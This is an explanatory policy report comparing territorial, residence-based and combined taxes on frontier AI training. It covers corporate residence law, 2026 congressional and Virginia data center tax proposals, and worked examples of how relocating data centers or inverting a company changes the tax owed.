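# Taxing frontier AI developers by corporate residence or by data center location

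## What do "residence" and "territory" mean in a tax on AI training?

Companies train large AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, often for months, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. The amount of calculation is called training compute, and a law can measure it in operations or in money. Frontier developers are the few companies that train at or near the largest scale in use. A government that wants to tax their training has to decide which training its tax covers. It can tax all training done in data centers on its soil, or it can tax its own companies on all their training, anywhere in the world. Data centers and companies can both move, but in different ways and at different costs, so the choice determines what a developer would have to move to avoid the tax.

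### What the tax is for

A corrective tax is meant to change what people do, whereas most taxes are meant to raise money. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard reasoning. A firm doesn't pay for the harm it does to outsiders, so it does too much of the harmful activity, and a tax equal to the harm from one more unit makes the firm pay for that harm. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, is expected to earn the developer $1.2 billion, and imposes $400 million of expected harm on everybody else (the numbers are invented). Without a tax, the developer goes ahead, but with a $400 million tax, it drops the run. A run expected to earn $2 billion would still go ahead, and on Pigou's reasoning it should, because it is worth more than its total cost, including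 the harm to others. In practice nobody has a good figure for the harm, which Faivre and Cen list among the main objections to corrective taxes.

Some harms depend on where the data center is. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. A tax that pushes the next data center out of Ohio helps those households. Location matters much less for the harms people fear most from frontier models. A model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, or that its developer cannot control, is about as dangerous to Ohio if it was trained in Norway. If a tax pushes that training abroad, the government loses the revenue and the danger remains. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, mention existential risk as one of the harms that AI development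 may impose on outsiders, but they analyze taxes meant to raise revenue rather than taxes meant to correct such harms.

Leakage is taxed activity that continues outside the reach of the tax instead of stopping or becoming safer. If a tax cuts training inside a country by 100 units, but developers cancel only 30 of those units and move the other 70 abroad, then training worldwide falls by 30 units and the leakage is 70%. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centers' electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for low-tax jurisdictions and send computation offshore. They think the risk is greatest where the taxed activity is mobile or intangible. Training seems to fit that description fairly well. It needs chips, power and a network connection, but it does not need to be near customers, and the developer can copy the finished model back home as a file.

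### The two bases

A tax base is whatever a tax applies to. Under a **territorial base**, as this report uses the term, the tax applies to training in data centers inside the taxing country, whoever owns the model. Under a **residence base**, it applies to all training by companies resident in the taxing country, wherever the data centers are. A **combined base** includes training covered by either base and counts each run once.

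| Who trains, and where | Territorial base | Residence base | Combined base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident developer, at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident developer, abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign developer, inside the country | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign developer, abroad | No | No | No |

The second row shows why people propose a residence base. A resident developer that moves its training to a foreign data center still owes the same tax. The third row shows the drawback of using residence alone, which is that a foreign rival could train inside the country untaxed. No version covers the last row, so a developer that can become a foreign company and train abroad escapes the tax entirely.

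The bases also differ in whom the government can collect the tax from. Faivre and Cen distinguish the base from the taxpayer, who is legally liable, and the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With a territorial base, the data center's operator can be the remitter, much as a shop passes on sales tax, and the meter is inside the country. Virginia's tax on data center electricity is territorial in this sense, and Faivre and Cen say it is apparently the first such tax in the United States. With a residence base, the operator may be a foreign company with no duty to report anything, which leaves the developer to declare its own training.

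Tax lawyers already use "territorial" in a different sense, to describe an income tax system that exempts most of the foreign business profits of a country's own resident companies. A worldwide system taxes those profits and usually gives a credit for tax paid abroad. Britain and Japan both moved to exemption in 2009, and the United States went part of the way in 2017. A country with a territorial income tax could still tax AI training by residence, including every run its resident developers carry out abroad.

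### Which companies are resident?

Countries determine a company's residence mainly by where it was incorporated or where people actually run it.

The United States determines a corporation's residence by where it is incorporated. Under Section 7701 of the Internal Revenue Code, a corporation is domestic if it was "created or organized" in the United States or under federal or state law. Every other corporation is foreign. The location of the offices, staff and directors makes no difference. If a Delaware company moved its chief executive and all its researchers to London, it would still be American for tax purposes. A Cayman Islands company with its whole laboratory in San Francisco would be foreign, unless it fell under special rules for companies that used to be American.

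The management test comes from a British case, *De Beers Consolidated Mines v Howe* (1906). De Beers was a diamond company formed under the law of the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa. Its mines, head office and shareholders' meetings were all at Kimberley, but most of its directors lived in England, and they settled nearly all the important business apart from the mining itself at meetings in London. The House of Lords ruled that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides", so De Beers owed British income tax as a resident. Under this test, a company resides where its top-level decisions are made, which for an ordinary company is where the board really does its work, even if its mines or data centers are elsewhere.

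Many countries now apply both tests and treat a company as resident if it meets either. Britain added incorporation to its test in 1988. Canada, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, India and China also combine some form of the two, though the details differ, and Australia, for example, also considers who controls the votes. A Delaware company whose board ran it from London would be resident in the United States under American law and in Britain under British law, and the two governments would have to use their tax treaty to resolve the conflict.

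Each test has a weakness as the basis for a tax on training. Incorporation is easy to check because it is a matter of public record, but founders choose the place freely when they start the company, and it need not be where the work happens. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, do most of their business in China but have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The management test is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a tax authority has to investigate where a company is actually managed, and directors can travel to hold their meetings in another country.

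### Residence belongs to each company

A large business is usually a group of companies, made up of a parent and its subsidiaries. The parent controls each subsidiary, usually by owning more than half of its shares. People use one name for the whole group in everyday speech, but company documents vary in what the name covers. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) uses "SpaceX" for only the parent, a Texas corporation, and "SpaceX Group" for the parent and its consolidated subsidiaries. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, the annual report of Google's parent for 2025, uses "Alphabet" for the parent and its subsidiaries together.

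Tax law mostly follows the narrower usage. Each company is a separate legal person that owns its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own tax, so each has its own residence and the group as a whole has none. Some countries let related domestic companies file a single return, but those returns generally exclude foreign subsidiaries.

Google's AI laboratory shows how hard it can be to say which company in a group is doing the training. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 cover DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company wholly owned by another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. The ultimate parent is Alphabet Inc. in the United States. DeepMind Technologies earned £1,325 million that year by providing research and development to other companies in the group. It has no direct employees. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who work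 for it, and they charged it about £1,012 million for staff and related costs. It made a profit of £231 million before tax and recorded a tax charge of £57 million.

It owns almost nothing that could train a model. Its books showed £176,000 of physical assets at the end of 2024. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of less than one megawatt, which is plausible for offices but far too little for frontier training. The computing must happen on machines that another company owns or rents.

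A British residence-based tax would reach DeepMind Technologies Limited, but that company might do no training to tax. The tax would not reach Alphabet Inc. merely because it owns that subsidiary. An American tax would reach Alphabet, which is a Delaware corporation, but DeepMind Technologies is foreign under section 7701, so training in its name would escape the tax unless the law had an extra rule for foreign subsidiaries. Either government would also have to define who "trains" a model. The candidates include the company that employs the researchers, the one that pays for the computing and the one that ends up owning the model, and in a corporate group these can be three companies in two or three countries.

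### One model, several places

Four facts about any developer need to be kept separate: where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters, who owns the data center, and where the training physically takes place. Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to its 10-K. It owns some of its data centers and leases others, mainly in Asia, Europe and North America. Alphabet could therefore train a model on any of these three continents without changing the parent company's residence.

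SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is a simpler case. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists Texas as both its state of incorporation and the location of its headquarters. In a passage of the filing that Willison (2026) quoted in May, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at its own data center, Colossus II. That site and its sister, Colossus, lie across the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, according to the news report *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The developer and the owner of the machines belong to the same group, and only the site is outside Texas.

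Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at the same two data centers. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco (*Form S-1*, 2026). Any model it trains at Colossus therefore has a developer incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, a Texan landlord, and a training site in Tennessee or Mississippi. Other Claude models may have other landlords. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the company's three main cloud suppliers. Anthropic is also setting up data centers for its own use, under the name Anthropic Direct, but outside partners find the land and power, manage the buildings and lease the computing to Anthropic.

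Anthropic's finances suggest that a developer needs to own little of the infrastructure it trains on. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Such a developer could move its training abroad by renting elsewhere once its contracts allow, and either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice.

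Everything in the Colossus example is currently inside the United States, so an American tax would collect the same amount from Anthropic's or SpaceX's training there on a territorial base as on a residence base. The amounts would differ only if part of the arrangement were in another country, as is already the case for Alphabet, which has a British research company and data centers in Europe and Asia.

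## Which base do current AI tax proposals use?

When Senator Ron Wyden published his AI tax proposal in August 2026, it joined roughly half a dozen competing Democratic plans for dealing with AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Most of the main AI tax proposals in Congress would tax data centers inside the United States. The big exception is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half the shares of large AI companies, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether those companies have to be American. None of the main proposals uses a pure residence base or taxes developers by the amount of training they do.

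### Wyden's tax on data center operators

The plan from Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, first appeared as a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Anyone operating a data center in the United States would pay a low single-digit percentage of its gross receipts, which are everything the data center earns before subtracting costs. The staff define the operator as the party that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services. That is often the owner, but if another company runs the data center, that company would owe the tax. The tax would apply regardless of the operator's nationality, so its base is territorial.

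SpaceX would owe the tax on the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays it for computing at Colossus. At an illustrative rate of 3%, that comes to $450 million a year, and SpaceX would presumably try to recover some of it from Anthropic. But SpaceX also trains its own Grok models there, and a tax on receipts alone would miss that training because SpaceX doesn't bill itself for it.

The staff's answer is to work out a minimum that the data center should have earned. The calculation starts with part of the cost of the buildings and machines, adds the year's rent, wages and electricity, and then adds a profit markup in line with the technology industry. The operator pays on whichever is larger:

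Tax = rate × the larger of (actual receipts, deemed minimum receipts)

If the counted costs are $2 billion for the year and the markup is 20%, the deemed minimum is $2.4 billion. At a 3% tax rate, a company that uses the whole data center itself would owe $72 million. These figures are also invented, because the staff gave neither a rate nor a markup.

The staff suggest applying the deemed minimum only to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets at original cost, and to any data center where a single customer takes more than half the services, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX far exceed $2 billion, so the rule would cover every American data center where Anthropic uses more than half the capacity. For developers on this scale, Wyden's tax starts to resemble a tax on the cost of computing, which is one way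 to measure training compute. But it doesn't distinguish training from other work, so a data center used only to answer customers' questions would owe as much as one with the same costs used to train a new model.

The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments at companies that don't sell computing or AI, and small local operators that don't supply the big cloud companies. All but the largest operators would also get a reduction for equipment that predates 2024, when the current building boom was beginning. If a fifth of a data center's assets by original cost are that old, its tax would fall by a fifth.

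### Data centers abroad and in orbit

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff left data centers outside the United States that serve the American market for further consideration. They said any rule against avoidance should take account of the American lead in advanced data centers and of non-tax barriers, which they did not list, that would keep companies from leaving anyway.

The "serving the American market" test is also hard to apply to training. A chatbot that answers Americans from a server in Canada clearly meets it. If an American developer rents machines in Norway for a training run, the Norwegian operator at least has an American customer. If the developer owns the Norwegian data center, it's hard to say that anyone has provided a service.

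The staff were more decisive about data centers in orbit. Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed building millions of them, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Under the white paper, services that an orbital data center provides to American customers would be taxable. If its operator argues that the machines are not an American asset, a withholding tax would apply to what American taxpayers pay to use it. The customer typically keeps back part of the payment and sends it to the government, which then doesn't have to pursue the seller.

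This rule depends on the customer rather than the location of the machines, so Congress could apply the same withholding tax to payments for computing in Norway as in space. That would take Wyden's tax a fair way towards a combined base, at least for rented computing. An American developer that owned its foreign data center would still pay nothing, because there would be no rent to withhold from. A developer that rented might try to avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary pay the rent.

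Wyden published draft legislation on October 23. In the announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026), he described the same two parts as before, a tax on operators and an end to several tax breaks for data centers. He added research and development credits to the tax breaks he would end. The announcement gives no sign that he had settled the question of foreign data centers or changed his mind about orbital ones, because it covers neither.

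### Warner, Salinas and Virginia

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which would remove a deduction rather than impose a new tax, as Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson explain in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. Warner's bill would end this for equipment in data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to developing or running AI, unless the building has one of the top two ratings for energy and environmental efficiency.

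A company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million in tax in the first year at the 21% corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total saving is the same, but most of it comes later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, before counting any effect on the size of the economy. Nearly all of that comes in the first five years, and by 2034 the bill slightly reduces annual revenue because companies are taking the deductions they had to postpone.

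Warner's bill is territorial in effect. Section 168 of the Internal Revenue Code already denies the immediate deduction for equipment used mainly outside the United States, so the bill would reduce an income tax advantage of building domestic data centers without changing the treatment of foreign ones.

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would tax data centers' electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data center that draws a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would owe about $88 million a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than ten times that amount every month. Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* would send a fifth of the revenue to the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

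The background to Virginia's electricity tax is a dispute over the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025. By June 2026 the exemption had become the main issue dividing House and Senate leaders over the budget, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption and instead charge data centers a fee on their diesel generators. All these measures apply only to data centers in Virginia. A state tax is easier to avoid than a federal one because a developer can choose a site in Ohio, for example, without leaving the country.

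### The Tax Foundation's objection

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson work at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors a neutral tax code and generally dislikes taxes on particular industries. They object that neither Warner's plan nor Wyden's applies to data centers outside the United States, so both may push data center investment overseas. Other AI investment could follow, and the United States might lose part of its advantage in attracting it.

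They also warn that a low rate on gross receipts can be a high rate on profit. The effective rate on profit is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. If an operator makes $10 of profit on $100 of receipts, a 4% tax on receipts takes $4, or 40% of the profit. If it makes only $2, the tax is twice the profit. An operator with thin margins therefore has a much stronger reason to move abroad than a "low single-digit" rate suggests.

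But Lautz and colleagues don't estimate how much investment would move. Their model covers only Warner's bill, and it predicts that the American economy would be less than 0.05% smaller in the long run, a small effect for a bill that supposedly threatens American AI investment. They may be right to worry more about Wyden's tax, but nobody can model it properly without a rate.

Wyden's staff had already partly answered this in the white paper by pointing to the American lead and to non-tax barriers. If power, chips and construction crews are hard to find elsewhere, a tax of a few percent of receipts may not make a developer leave. I expect this answer to hold up better for Wyden's tax than for a corrective one.

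A 3% charge adds $30 million to a $1 billion computing bill. The corrective tax in the earlier example was $400 million on a run of the same cost, and a developer that tolerates the 3% charge might well leave over a tax that large.

### Sanders's tax on AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders would tax the companies themselves. His bill, S. 4825, reached the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*S 4825*, 2026). The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), in the text that Sanders published, would require each large AI company to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would fall by half.

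The main charge applies once. After that, whenever the company issues more shares, including shares for its employees, it must give the Treasury an equal number. Half of any money from new investors would therefore benefit the public, which would make it more expensive for a developer to fund training by selling shares.

A company would owe the tax if it has an AI business and takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. A developer with less AI revenue would owe nothing, however large its model. Sanders defines an AI business broadly, to include AI data centers, their chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, and "AI services". AI services are defined as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a number the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods change. This compute threshold applies only to AI services, so a chip maker or data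 center landlord could owe the tax without training a model.

For the $200 million test, the bill uses a grouping rule from section 52 of the tax code, which broadly treats companies under more than 50% common ownership as one, so a developer could not stay below the limit by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. But the rule only adds up receipts, and does not make the parent liable for a subsidiary's tax or treat a foreign subsidiary as an American company.

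Companies with other lines of business would also have to separate their AI business within 90 days, and the tax would then apply to the separated company. Alphabet, for example, would have to split because it also sells advertising.

Because the tax is on shares, an American developer would owe the same number of shares even if it moved all its training runs to Norway. In that respect the bill works like a residence-based tax, and it includes a clause aimed at companies that try to avoid the tax by placing themselves under a foreign parent company.

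### Does "any corporation or partnership" include foreign ones?

Sanders applies the tax to "any corporation or partnership" that meets the tests, and his definition does not require it to be American. Read literally, this includes foreign companies. The tax code treats a foreign corporation as one kind of corporation, and Congress normally writes "domestic corporation" when it wants only American ones. Sanders does that in the clause on foreign parents, which refers to "a domestic corporation which is an applicable AI company". The word "domestic" would be unnecessary there if every applicable AI company were American.

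Sanders's $200 million test has no geographical limit either, so a foreign company could meet it through sales to customers with no connection to the United States. Congress has written such limits before. The minimum tax it created in 2017 for companies that make large payments to foreign affiliates counts a foreign corporation's receipts only if they are connected with a business in the United States.

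A foreign company would have decent arguments that it does not owe the tax. American courts generally presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and "any corporation" may not be clear enough. The clause on foreign parents is also some evidence that the drafters thought becoming foreign would help a company avoid the tax. It is limited evidence, because the clause makes the new parent American for the whole tax code and so would matter even if foreign companies already owed this tax.

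As written, the bill has no residence test, so the United States would claim half the shares in Alibaba's AI business even though the parent is a Cayman Islands company. An order to issue shares would be harder to enforce against that parent than against a Delaware corporation, because its shares exist under Cayman law. A court might limit the bill to American companies, which would make it a true residence-based tax, or to companies that do business in the United States, which would make it broader.

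### Taxes on use

Some progressives want to tax tokens, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. A token tax is mainly a tax on using a finished model. If the government collects it on sales to customers in the country, as many countries do with sales tax on foreign streaming services, the seller can't lower its tax by moving its data centers or headquarters. But a developer that trained a dangerous model and never sold access to it would pay nothing, unless the tax also covered tokens processed during training.

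### Revenue or risk

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had settled what they wanted it to achieve. They list worries about jobs, the environment, society and global security, and proposals to tax computing power, energy and windfall profits. The proposals in Congress mostly concern money and give some attention to local harms.

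| Proposal | What it charges | Tie to the country | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data center receipts | Place of the data center, or the customer if it is in orbit | Money for affected workers and communities |
| Warner | AI data center equipment, through a slower deduction | Place of the equipment, in effect | Revenue and greener buildings |
| Salinas | Data center electricity | Place of the data center | Revenue, partly for environmental cleanup |
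| Virginia | Data center electricity | Place of the data center | State revenue |
| Sanders | Company shares | The company, with no residence test | Public ownership and some control |
| Token taxes | Use of models | Usually the customer or the seller | Sharing the gains from AI |

Wyden's staff promise that their proposals "will not end data center development". That is an advantage in a tax meant to raise money, but a corrective tax on frontier training would be worthwhile only if it stopped or changed some training.

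Sanders's proposal comes closest to addressing risk, though through control of the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allow. The commission's stated goals include public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness. The directors it appoints could put these goals ahead of profit, and might delay a dangerous training run. The tax itself gives a developer no direct reason to delay one, because a company that doubles its training still owes half its shares. The commission would also have mixed incentives, because the fund it manages grows when AI companies do well, and Congress could spend about 5% of the fund's value each year on payments and services for the public.

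### Since the November elections

Since the November 2026 elections, the most visible action in Congress on data centers has concerned electricity bills. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). One provision would make AI companies and data center developers pay for the power and grid upgrades their facilities need. This is a charge for costs, not a tax, but it also depends on data center location, so a developer training abroad would not pay it.

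The vote is a poor measure of support for taxing AI, because the bill is mostly about speeding up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and the senators who voted against taking it up included Elizabeth Warren, a leading advocate of AI taxes. Sanders, Warner and Salinas will have to reintroduce their tax bills after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Wyden's October text is still a discussion draft.

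## What happens to the tax bill when the data centers move, and when the company moves?

Suppose a frontier developer is resident in the taxing country and spends $10 billion a year on training compute, $6 billion of it at home and $4 billion abroad. The tax is 10% of the cost. Spending $10 billion a year is realistic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. That is more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI, a research group, gives for Anthropic's training in the whole of 2025.

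A few assumptions keep the example simple. One resident company does all the training at the start, and the law treats whichever company signs and pays for the computing as the one that trains. No foreign government taxes the training, so there are no credits for foreign tax to work out. The developer also trains the same amount whatever happens, although a corrective tax ought to make it cancel some runs. The bills are then:

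Territorial tax = 10% × all training at home

Residence tax = 10% × all training by resident companies

Combined tax = 10% × (all training at home + training abroad by resident companies)

Before anything moves, the developer owes $0.6 billion on the territorial base and $1.0 billion on either of the others.

### Moving the data centers

If the developer moves $5 billion of its home training to data centers abroad, leaving $1 billion at home, its territorial bill falls from $0.6 billion to $0.1 billion. It still owes $1.0 billion on a residence or combined base, because a resident company does all $10 billion of the training.

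The developer hasn't cancelled any training, so the leakage is 100%, and the government collects $500 million a year less than it expected.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports a similar result for Britain. When computing moves offshore in the simulation, revenue falls only under a tax tied to the location of the servers. A levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raises the same amount whether the servers are in London or Oregon. This follows from what each tax applies to, as in the example here, and a government can't use it to estimate how much computing would actually leave.

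The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes taxing compute, thinks a compute tax would drive away a lot of investment. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) warns, as the Tax Foundation does, that investment would go elsewhere, and adds that developers are already looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates because of political resistance to data centers in the United States. The objection is much weaker against a residence-based tax, because building in Brazil would not lower the developer's tax bill. Against that tax, ITIF would have to argue that the developer itself would leave or that foreign rivals would take its place.

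### Moving the company

In this case, the data centers are back in their original locations and the developer becomes foreign. An existing company usually does this through an inversion, a deal that puts a new foreign parent above it while its shareholders keep most of the group. The arithmetic assumes that the taxing country accepts the new parent as foreign.

Adding a new parent does not by itself lower the tax bill. In the most common kind of inversion, the old American company survives as a subsidiary of the new parent, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Reversing the Expatriation of Profits Offshore Act* (2002) explains. If that subsidiary still signs the computing contracts, a resident company is still doing the training, so the residence and combined bills both stay at $1.0 billion.

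The developer has to move the contracts as well. Suppose the new parent takes over the $4 billion of training abroad and leaves the rest with the old company. The bill is then $0.6 billion on all three bases. If the parent also takes over the $6 billion of home training, the residence bill falls to zero. The combined bill stays at $0.6 billion because the combined base includes training inside the country, whoever does it.

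American companies avoided tax on their profits in two stages. They first reincorporated abroad, which involved "little or no immediate operational change", according to *Testimony of Pamela Olson, Assistant Secretary (Tax Policy)*, given to senators in 2002. They then restructured further to put their foreign operations out of reach of American tax. These steps could themselves be taxable, even if no employees moved.

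The hypothetical developer likewise has moved no chips or researchers and trains the same models in the same buildings, but its residence tax bill has fallen from $1.0 billion to zero. A country worried about electricity prices near its data centers would get no relief from this move.

Whether the developer needs an inversion depends on how the law treats subsidiaries. If the tax depended only on which company signs the contracts, a foreign subsidiary could sign them and the developer would not need a new parent.

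### Moving both

If the developer moves $5 billion of training abroad and the new foreign parent also signs all the contracts, the home country can tax only the $1 billion of training that remains there. The developer then owes $0.1 billion on a territorial or combined base and nothing on a residence base.

| What the developer does | Territorial bill | Residence bill | Combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
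| Stays as it is | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Moves $5 billion of home training abroad | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Adds a foreign parent, but the resident company keeps the contracts | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Adds a foreign parent that signs all the contracts | $0.6 billion | $0 | $0.6 billion |
| Moves the training, and the foreign parent signs all the contracts | $0.1 billion | $0 | $0.1 billion |

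The developer can avoid most of the tax on a territorial base by moving its data centers, and all of the tax on a residence base by moving the company. On the combined base, it must move both to avoid most of the tax. Moving only the data centers saves nothing, moving only the company saves $0.4 billion of the $1.0 billion bill, and moving both saves $0.9 billion.

Under a combined tax, a resident developer owes its government the same amount on a run in Norway as on a domestic run. If the developer moves its residence abroad, it owes that government tax only on the domestic run, so it has the same reason to build data centers abroad as under a purely territorial tax. A government with a combined base should therefore worry about losing the company even if the data centers seem settled.

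In *Fundamental Reform Options*, Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for taxes on profit. Taxing profit where a business operates encourages it to operate elsewhere. Taxing profit where the parent company is resident removes that incentive, as long as the parent stays put, but creates "enormous pressure" on the parent to leave and on new businesses to start abroad. They think a country is unlikely to tax by residence alone, because foreign companies could then operate there untaxed while its own companies paid, and more likely to add a residence tax to its existing tax.

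In the example, a foreign rival with the same $6 billion of training in the country and $4 billion elsewhere would owe nothing on a residence base, while the resident developer would owe $1.0 billion. On a combined base, the rival would owe $0.6 billion, leaving a gap of $0.4 billion. The resident developer would save that amount by becoming foreign, and no combined base can close the gap without also taxing what foreign companies do abroad.

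The American worldwide income tax had a similar gap in 2002. The Senate Finance Committee explained that foreign corporations owed tax only on income with enough connection to the United States. Companies inverted in that period partly to take advantage of this.

The research summary *Economic Theory of the Optimal Taxation of Multinational Profit* is more pessimistic. It doubts the case for taxing either parent companies or productive activities, because both are mobile, and looks for a tax base that is harder to move. Combining the two bases doesn't really solve this problem, since both can move, but it can make leaving more expensive. Whether that is enough depends on how the cost of leaving compares with the tax.

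### When does a move pay?

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, use a simple rule in their study of the European carbon market. A firm relocates if its profit at home is less than its profit abroad minus the cost of relocating. If the developer would earn the same before tax in either place, apart from any extra running costs, the rule becomes:

Move if the present value of the tax saved > one-off costs + present value of continuing costs

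Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents now, and a dollar the year after is worth about 83 cents. The total present value of a constant yearly payment that continues forever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. Saving $0.4 billion a year forever is therefore worth $0.4 billion ÷ 0.10, or $4 billion.

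If the move also adds $0.1 billion a year in costs, those costs have a present value of $1 billion. The developer would then gain by moving only if the one-off costs were below $3 billion.

Applied to the bills above, the rule gives the most that each move could cost, including continuing costs, before it stopped being worthwhile.

| Move | Territorial base | Residence base | Combined base |
|---|---|---|---|
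| $5 billion of home training | $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| The company and its contracts | $0 | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Both | $5 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |

Suppose moving the company would cost $6 billion and moving the data centers would cost $4 billion, in present value. Under a territorial tax, the developer moves its data centers, spending $4 billion to save $5 billion. Under a residence tax, it moves the company, spending $6 billion to save $10 billion. Under a combined tax, it stays, because moving only the company would cost $6 billion to save $4 billion, and moving both would cost $10 billion to save $9 billion. The government therefore collects the full $1.0 billion a year from the combined tax, whereas the developer would have avoided most or all of either of the other two taxes.

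But if the data centers could move for $2 billion, making both moves would cost $8 billion and be worthwhile, even though neither move is worthwhile alone. If the government looked at each move separately, it might conclude that its tax was safe and then lose both the company and most of the training.

A combined tax could also drive away a company that would have stayed under a territorial tax. Suppose moving the company cost $3 billion and moving the data centers cost $6 billion. Under a territorial tax, the developer would move neither. Under a combined tax, it would move the company abroad and keep training in the same data centers. The government would collect $0.6 billion a year under either tax, but if the company left, the government might lose other taxes and some influence.

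In this example, the combined tax always raises at least as much from the developer as the territorial or residence tax would, provided that moving both the data centers and the company costs the sum of moving each alone. That is a strong point in its favor, but the comparison leaves out companies that were never resident and counts only the revenue from this tax.

### The value of leaving depends on more than the rate

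If the developer expects Congress to repeal the tax after five years, a saving of $0.4 billion a year is worth only about $1.5 billion today, and spending $3 billion on a new parent would make little sense. If the tax is permanent and the saving grows by 5% a year from $0.4 billion, its present value is $8 billion, twice what it would be without growth. Anthropic's spending has grown far faster than that, so a developer deciding whether to leave would probably care more about the tax on its future training than about this year's bill.

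A company deciding whether to leave also considers its whole tax bill, whereas a company deciding whether to do one more training run considers the tax on that run. *Evaluating Tax Policy for Location Decisions* (Devereux and Griffith, 2003) makes this distinction for taxes on profit. When an investor chooses between two locations, the relevant measure is the effective average tax rate, which is the rate on the whole investment rather than on the last dollar invested.

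This gives a government some room in designing a corrective tax. Suppose it exempts the first $8 billion of a resident developer's training each year and charges 20% on the rest. The developer in the example would owe $0.4 billion instead of $1.0 billion, so it would have less reason to leave. But each additional $1 billion of training would add $200 million in tax, twice as much as under the flat 10%. If the developer grew beyond $16 billion of training a year, it would owe more than under the flat tax, and a developer that expects to reach that size will take this into account.

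In the European carbon market, governments gave factories free emission permits based mainly on past activity, and a factory that closed lost them. Factories could sell any permits they didn't need, so they had a reason to stay and still had a reason to cut emissions. A government taxing AI training could similarly return a fixed sum each year to developers that remain resident. The sum couldn't depend on how much they train, or it would cancel part of the tax.

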